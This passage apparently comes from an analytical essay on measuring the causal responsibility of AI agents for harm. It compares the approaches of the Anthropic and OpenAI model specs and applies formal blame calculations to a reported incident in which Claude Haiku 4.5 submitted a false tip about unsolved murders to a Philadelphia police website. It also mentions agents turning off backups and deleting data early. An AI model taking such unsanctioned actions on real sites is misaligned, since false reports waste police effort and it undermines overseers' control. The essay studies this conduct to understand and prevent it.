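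The last of these instructions matches the test that compares an action with doing nothing. The others fit the formal measures less closely. Asking what Claude's help adds is a but-for comparison, which would excuse the early deletion, but Anthropic makes it one consideration among several, so it need not excuse anything by itself. The degree of responsibility ignores how distant a cause is from the harm, since the first event in a chain can have a degree of 1. The lower standard for harm through another person's free choice resembles the legal doctrine of intervening causes. That standard is better suited to a model that answers a chemistry question than to an agent that turns off backups.

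OpenAI relies more on the limits of the assistant's task. In the late-2025 editions of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, it tells the assistant not to adopt goals of its own, such as enforcing the law or morality, and asks agents to control the side effects of their work. The first instruction rules out a general duty to prevent harm. The second covers damage an agent does while carrying out a task, but the agent would still need a causal test to decide which changes are effects of its work.

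### A false tip to the police

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. In October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on several real websites. Anthropic called the impact minimal. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026), the tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

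The obvious danger of a false tip is that detectives follow it up. Let *Tip* be 1 if the agent sends it, *Spam* be 1 if it is marked as spam, and *Followed* be 1 if detectives act on it:

*Followed* = min(*Tip*, 1 − *Spam*) = min(1, 0) = 0

This model assumes that the spam mark kept detectives from acting on the false tip. If so, no investigation was wasted, and the agent's degree of responsibility for a wasted investigation is 0, because the test for an actual cause first requires the outcome to have happened. The tip did have smaller effects, including a false entry on the site and the work of dealing with it afterwards. But if we look only at wasted investigations, an agent that sent a false tip gets the same result as an agent that sent none.

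The answer is different if we calculate it before the tip is sent. Suppose that one false tip in 20 gets past the spam filter and wastes ten hours of detectives' time. The expected harm is then half an hour per tip, and the degree of blame for a wasted investigation is 1/20. Once we learn that the tip was marked as spam, both fall to 0. A thousand such tips would waste an expected 500 hours, though about 950 of them would look harmless afterwards.

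The estimate depends on the agent correctly identifying its environment. If an agent mistakes a live website for a test page, it will expect no harm. A designer could have the agent treat every website as real unless it has proof otherwise.

Another remedy is to count the act itself as a bad outcome. If "a false statement reached an outside organisation" is on the list of bad facts, then that outcome happened and the agent's submission was a but-for cause of it, so the spam filter doesn't change the verdict. The designer has to think of the act in advance, but an investigator can then learn from a near miss without waiting for a tip that leads detectives to visit someone.

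The same reasoning applies to the two-month delay. Because the filter stopped the tip, earlier detection would not have saved any detective's time, so by a test made after the event, the delay caused no wasted investigation. If the tip had got past the filter, the police might have worked on it for two months before anyone told them it was false.
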